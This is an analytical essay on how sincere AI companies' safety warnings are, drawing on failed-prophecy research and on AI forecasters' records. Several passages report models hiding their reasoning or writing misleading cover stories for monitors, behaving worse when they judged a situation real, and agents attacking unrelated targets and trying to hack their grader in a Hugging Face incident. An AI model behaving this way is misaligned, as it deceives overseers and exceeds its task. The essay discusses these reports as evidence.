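If Korbak is right, OpenAI punished a safety researcher for dealing with the kind of outsider that Altman had just agreed should watch the industry more closely. That would be strong evidence that its support for oversight was insincere. If OpenAI is right, it enforced rules that a company afraid of AI would especially need, since leaked information about a dangerous model could help thieves or careless rivals. The public can't yet tell which account is true, so the dismissals are weak evidence either way.

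They do affect how to interpret other employees' silence. Silence about a company's account of its safety work is reassuring only if employees feel free to contradict it. After October, OpenAI's staff had more reason to keep quiet, whatever the company intended.

### What employees said in November

Some employees spoke to journalists anyway. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's listing, Mills reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates had told Axios that the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

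Researchers usually monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared the executives would choose profit over safety.

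The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are a small part of two large companies. They may also be unusually worried, since worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. But they described test results as well as feelings. Both companies responded with statements about safety measures, and neither said in the replies Mills quotes that the models were safe.

One proposal under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. A company would give up sales of the model itself, but it could still use the model for research, including building the next one, and sell the results. Keeping models internal also wouldn't necessarily reduce the danger, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded this, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If executives fear losing control of AI, restricting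 what they train and how they use it themselves would be a more convincing response than restricting what they sell.

### The acts compared

In the table, "sincere belief" covers both risk assessment and an apocalyptic movement, because either could lead a company to make a sacrifice. "None" marks acts that sincere and insincere companies would be about equally likely to take, and acts whose facts are too unclear to judge.

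| Company | Act | Cost to the company | Reading favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Held back the first Claude, 2022 | Perhaps the lead in chatbots | Sincere belief |
| Anthropic | Admitted METR, 2026 | Some embarrassment, and it can end the access | Risk assessment, weakly |
| Anthropic | Limited Mythos Preview, 2026 | Lost sales, offset by publicity | None |
| Anthropic | Asked for a government power to block releases | Nothing unless it becomes law | Sincere belief, weakly |
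| Anthropic | Weakened its promise to pause | Some trust | Self-interest, weakly |
| Anthropic | Listed its shares | None, and it raised $81.3 billion | None |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 | Little | Self-interest, weakly |
| OpenAI | Withheld computing power promised for safety | Some trust and senior researchers | Self-interest |
| OpenAI | Has not used its charter promise to assist a rival | Nothing | None |
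| OpenAI | Postponed its listing | Later access to investors' money | None |
| OpenAI | Dismissed three safety researchers | Their work and some trust | None, while the facts are in dispute |
| Google | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety document | Criticism | Self-interest, weakly |
| Google DeepMind | Barred public talk of extinction | Little | None, but it counts against fear as advertising |
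| xAI | Released Grok 4 without a safety report | Criticism | Self-interest |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | Possible duties and lawsuits | Sincere belief, weakly |
| All four | Kept training more capable models | Very large spending, in the hope of larger returns | None |

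## How the warners treat failed predictions and new evidence

People can make real sacrifices for a belief and still cling to it after events prove it wrong. Critics often expect this of the AI warners because of a famous idea in psychology that believers become more fervent when their prophecy fails. That idea comes largely from a study of one small group near Chicago that badly misdescribed what the group did.

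### The flood of December 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in a Chicago suburb, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

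In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they wrote that the group made little effort to win converts before the date. No saucer came, and early on 21 December Martin reported a new message saying that her followers had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group then began calling newspapers to share the news. The psychologists argued that people who have given up a lot for a belief, and have fellow believers around them, find it too painful to admit a mistake. They look for converts instead, because the belief seems truer if more people share it. A year later Festinger published a general theory of this discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance.

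In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Thomas Kelly compared the book with the researchers' notes, some from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. The notes show that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin's messages ordered her to spread the news. Her most important follower, a doctor named Charles Laughead, sent her prophecy to editors and publishers. A magazine printed it in September, although the book says that apparently nobody did. Before the flood was due, members tried hard to persuade five visiting teenagers, telling them that only 144,000 people would be saved.

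The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for about as long, but the book presents this as eager recruiting.

Riecken even helped to bring about the reaction he was there to observe. Martin's followers called him Brother Henry and thought he had a special spiritual role. When the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then came back and claimed that his doubts had gone. Martin did not write the message calling off the flood until after that.

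The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on channelling messages for decades. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, but these contain no defence of the flood prophecy.

Kelly goes slightly too far in saying that every major claim in the book is false. Some members kept their faith for at least a few days, and Kelly found no record that Laughead formally recanted. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like reinterpreting a prophecy than abandoning it. But the claim that made the book famous, that the failure set off a burst of recruiting, has mostly not held up. Later researchers who studied a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses didn't find such a burst either.

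### Groups that survive and groups that vanish

A religious group could outlive its prophecy without recruiting anyone. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that most do, because a prediction is only one of the things that hold them together. Members also share rituals, friendships and a wider picture of the universe. Melton starts from three ways of adapting that an earlier scholar, Joseph Zygmunt, had described:

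- Members admit that they got the date wrong, and set a new one or a vaguer one.
- They blame some force, inside or outside the group, for interfering.
- They say that the prophecy came true after all, at least in part.

Melton thinks that groups usually end up claiming that a failed prediction was fulfilled. In the 1960s, for example, an Englishman named Richard Grave said that a Christlike being would reveal himself by Christmas 1967 "through the medium of nuclear evolution". His followers around the world expected an event that everyone could see. When nothing happened, one of them said that spiritual energies were pouring into the world and that people didn't understand them, which nobody could check.

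Kelly (2025) replies in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that scholars mostly study the groups that survived. Suppose 100 groups make failed prophecies and 80 of them collapse. If scholars find 18 of the 20 survivors but only 4 of the 80 that collapsed, they will conclude that 82% of groups survive, when only 20% do. Kelly says that of Melton's five examples of survival, two groups fell apart immediately, one lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to another.

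Kelly concludes that a failed prophecy most often ends the group. Groups that base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, do better than those that depend on a leader's private revelations.

Believers apparently don't usually double down when a prediction fails, which weakens the argument that the AI warners can be dismissed because believers always do. But the warners' persistence isn't strong evidence that they are right, because AI companies have customers and payrolls and would survive many bad forecasts. Zygmunt's list is more useful than either generalisation, because we can check whether a particular person has moved a date, blamed someone else or claimed a partial success.

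### Honest revision and rescue

Honest forecasters move dates too, and sometimes an outside force really does interfere. Four habits distinguish them from people who are rescuing a belief:

- They state a forecast in advance, precisely enough for other people to say that it failed.
- Their revisions go in both directions.
- They keep a public record of their old forecasts, including the bad ones.
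- Their central claim can lose probability, and they can say what would make it do so.

The last habit is the hardest to keep, and it matters because of a rule in probability theory. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible result of new evidence, weighted by how likely that result is. Suppose someone puts the danger from AI at 10% and is waiting for a safety test that has a one-in-four chance of going badly. If a bad result would raise their estimate to 25%, a good result must lower it to 5%, because 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%.

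Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a one-in-four chance of a bad test result, is being inconsistent if they would go up to 25% after a bad result but stay at 10% after a good one. Their estimate should already be 13.75%, the average of those two figures weighted by the chance of each result. An AI model may behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested, so a worried person can reasonably treat good behaviour as weak evidence and lower their estimate only to 9%. But then a bad result should raise it only to 13%.

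A forecaster who repeatedly revises in the same direction isn't necessarily dishonest, since new evidence can be unexpected in the same way several times. But if other people can predict the direction of the next revision, the forecaster should already have made it.

### Forecasts that came due

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 is the false alarm that critics bring up most. The company feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, but when it published the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI deserves some credit for naming the harms it feared and reporting what it found. But it gave no probability or deadline, so its warning was more a possibility than a forecast. The harms it feared were also far less severe than extinction.

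Yudkowsky's early predictions were much bolder and did fail. In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. A few years later his institute expected to complete a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. He has since publicly disowned much of this early work. He also changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would be benevolent, which matters more than the dates. He had first assumed that it would be, and wanted to build one quickly.

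That is a real revision, and it meant Yudkowsky had to give up his original project. But he now mostly declines to say when superintelligence will arrive. This may be honest, but making a date vaguer is also one of the responses on Zygmunt's list, and it makes him harder to prove wrong. One exception is a 2017 bet in which the economist Bryan Caplan gave him $100 and Yudkowsky agreed to repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030.

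Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within about five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that he has admitted the mistake. Musk has been less forthcoming. In 2024 he said that AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and he later gave the same forecast for 2026. This fits the pattern Zygmunt described, of moving a date after it has passed with little explanation.

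Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn he said this was true at Anthropic, but it was far from true of programming in general. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), an anonymous and hostile scorecard, accuses him of quietly narrowing the claim after the deadline passed. The complaint is fair, because he hadn't said whose code he meant and afterwards chose the reading that suited him. But he was right about the direction, since AI was writing most of the code at the biggest AI firms by mid-2026.

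In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. That forecast can't fail before May 2030, and even then people could dispute whether it had failed, because he said only that AI "could" eliminate the jobs.

### The authors of "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and his colleague Eli Lifland have the most complete record of forecasts. In April 2025 they and others published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past forecasts. The table shows the date by which each man gave AI a 50% chance of matching top human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The April 2026 figures apply the shift of about a year and a half reported in AI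 Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

When the authors pushed their dates back in late 2025, newspapers reported that they had postponed doomsday. Several of these reports compared two different kinds of date. The scenario used 2027 because the authors thought it the most likely single year, while the later figures were the dates by which the probability reached 50%. Kokotajlo's own 50% date was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

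In November 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admitted that their forecasting model had been wrong. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They now put the chance of AI outperforming top experts before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

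Kokotajlo and Lifland do well on three of the four habits. They publish dated forecasts, keep the old ones public, and have revised them both earlier and later before the predicted dates arrived. They also graded their own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, found that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

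The record has weaknesses too. The November change relied heavily on one report, and METR itself wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The authors have also used several overlapping milestones, such as an AI that replaces programmers and one that replaces researchers, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge their accuracy. And Lifland says that he brought his date forward in mid-2024 at least partly because he had been spending time around people who expected AI sooner. Critics who call the warners a movement would expect such influence, although Lifland disclosed it himself.

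The table records only when the authors expect very capable AI, so it doesn't show whether evidence could make their central claim less probable. They could be right to the month about when such AI arrives and still be wrong that it will kill anyone.

### Who expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI's abilities and found that most groups had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public expected the least, and AI experts were also too cautious. If the warners were simply prone to exaggeration, their forecasts should have been too high, but only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Todd suggests that if these leaders said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

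Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few who had expected results like this, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

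"Almost everyone" is too strong, however. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a different group of forecasters, whose median guess for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also close on several other tests, and badly underestimated progress only on a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62% and AI reached 82%.

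The sceptics have been wrong about what AI can do in tests, but so far mostly right about how quickly it would change ordinary work. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on jobs by now, and there hasn't been one.

The company leaders will soon face a harder test. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly the country of geniuses that Amodei imagines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before this year's acceleration, put the chance of this at about 6%. It gave the company some credit for making a prediction, but called for a more precise one, with intermediate predictions that would show earlier whether it was on track.

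### From capability to extinction

Forecasting what AI can do is only part of forecasting extinction. For AI to kill everyone by 2036, for example, somebody has to build a superintelligence, people have to lose control of it, and it has to kill them all. Suppose a warner and a sceptic agree that superintelligence has a 50% chance of being built by 2036 and, if people lose control of it, a 50% chance of killing everyone. They disagree only about how likely people are to lose control.

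| | Chance of losing control | Risk if superintelligence is 50% likely | Risk if it is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner | 30% | 7.5% | 13.5% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 0.25% | 0.45% |

Rapid progress nearly doubles both estimates, but the warner's is still 30 times the sceptic's. Correct predictions about what AI will be able to do don't strengthen the warner's case about whether it can be controlled. Similarly, Ehrlich was right that the world's population would keep growing but wrong about the famines he predicted.

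Predictions about how models behave are more relevant, because they concern the step in the argument that people disagree about. They are useful only if they specify which results would support each side.

| Question | Result that should raise concern | Result that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Do models seek access or resources that their task doesn't need? | More capable models do it more often | It becomes rarer as models improve |
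| Do models behave well only when they recognise a test? | They behave worse when they think the situation is real | They behave the same |
| Does safety training keep working? | Methods that worked on one generation fail on the next | The same methods work for several generations |
| Can researchers find hidden aims? | They miss aims that colleagues have planted in a model | They find the planted aims reliably, and none in ordinary models |

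A test model at Anthropic behaved worse when researchers made it treat the situation as real, which should raise concern slightly. The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence. Amodei, who called the agents "a fanatically devoted collective", wrote in September that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them.

That description fits poorly with his claim in January that models don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. He may be able to reconcile the two, since one incident doesn't show how models usually behave. But the incident should have made the older argument about power-seeking somewhat more plausible to him.

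Other evidence counts against the warnings. Today's language models understand that covering the universe with smiley faces, as the AI in Yudkowsky's 2013 example does, isn't what anyone means by happiness. His defenders reply that he never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people, only that it would care. That position is consistent, but anyone who holds it should say what a model would have to do to show that it cared.

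### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

Amodei's biggest public revision concerns the policy of slowing AI down. In his September essay he wrote that this "made little sense" when people first proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for signs of danger was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought, models had become "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so extra time would be useful.

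This change of mind is what we would expect if he was soberly assessing the risk. He changed his view after AI began speeding up its own development and after a serious incident, and he explained why each mattered. But he was describing his 2023 view three years later, and he has also given another reason. As late as January 2026 he wrote that slowing the technology substantially was untenable because others would keep building it. That problem remained in September, when he proposed dealing with it through agreements and export controls.

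His argument about 2023 is also weaker than he makes it sound. He writes in the same essay that society needs more time for public debate about AI, which was just as true then. Governments could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors, even if the models weren't yet worth studying.

Self-interest would explain both positions. In 2023 Anthropic was behind, and the proposed pause would have stopped it from training anything more powerful than OpenAI's best model. By September 2026 it was ahead, and Karpf notes that it had just made a profit two quarters in a row. A slowdown that applied to everyone would have helped protect its lead.

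Self-interest could explain almost any position here. Altman and Musk backed the slowdown while they were behind, and a company that is behind also benefits if the leader slows down. A better test would be whether Amodei still wanted a slowdown if Anthropic lost its lead. If he did, greed would be a poor explanation. He has at least slowed some of his own company's work. His November essay disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a training run, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

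People who see an apocalyptic movement can point out that Amodei changed his position at about the same time as his colleagues, whose petition for slower development came two months before his essay. But if he is following a creed, he follows only part of it, since he turned down the movement's main request in 2023 and still rejects a pause. Lifland, by contrast, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that companies should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate with China. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead.

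People who see this as the old pattern of failed prophecy can point out that the alarm has grown and the deadline has come closer. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a group of agents could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Evaluators can test this forecast without waiting for a disaster, because it concerns an ability rather than extinction itself. If they find nothing close to that ability by September 2027, he could reasonably say that slower development had delayed it only if the companies had in fact slowed down.
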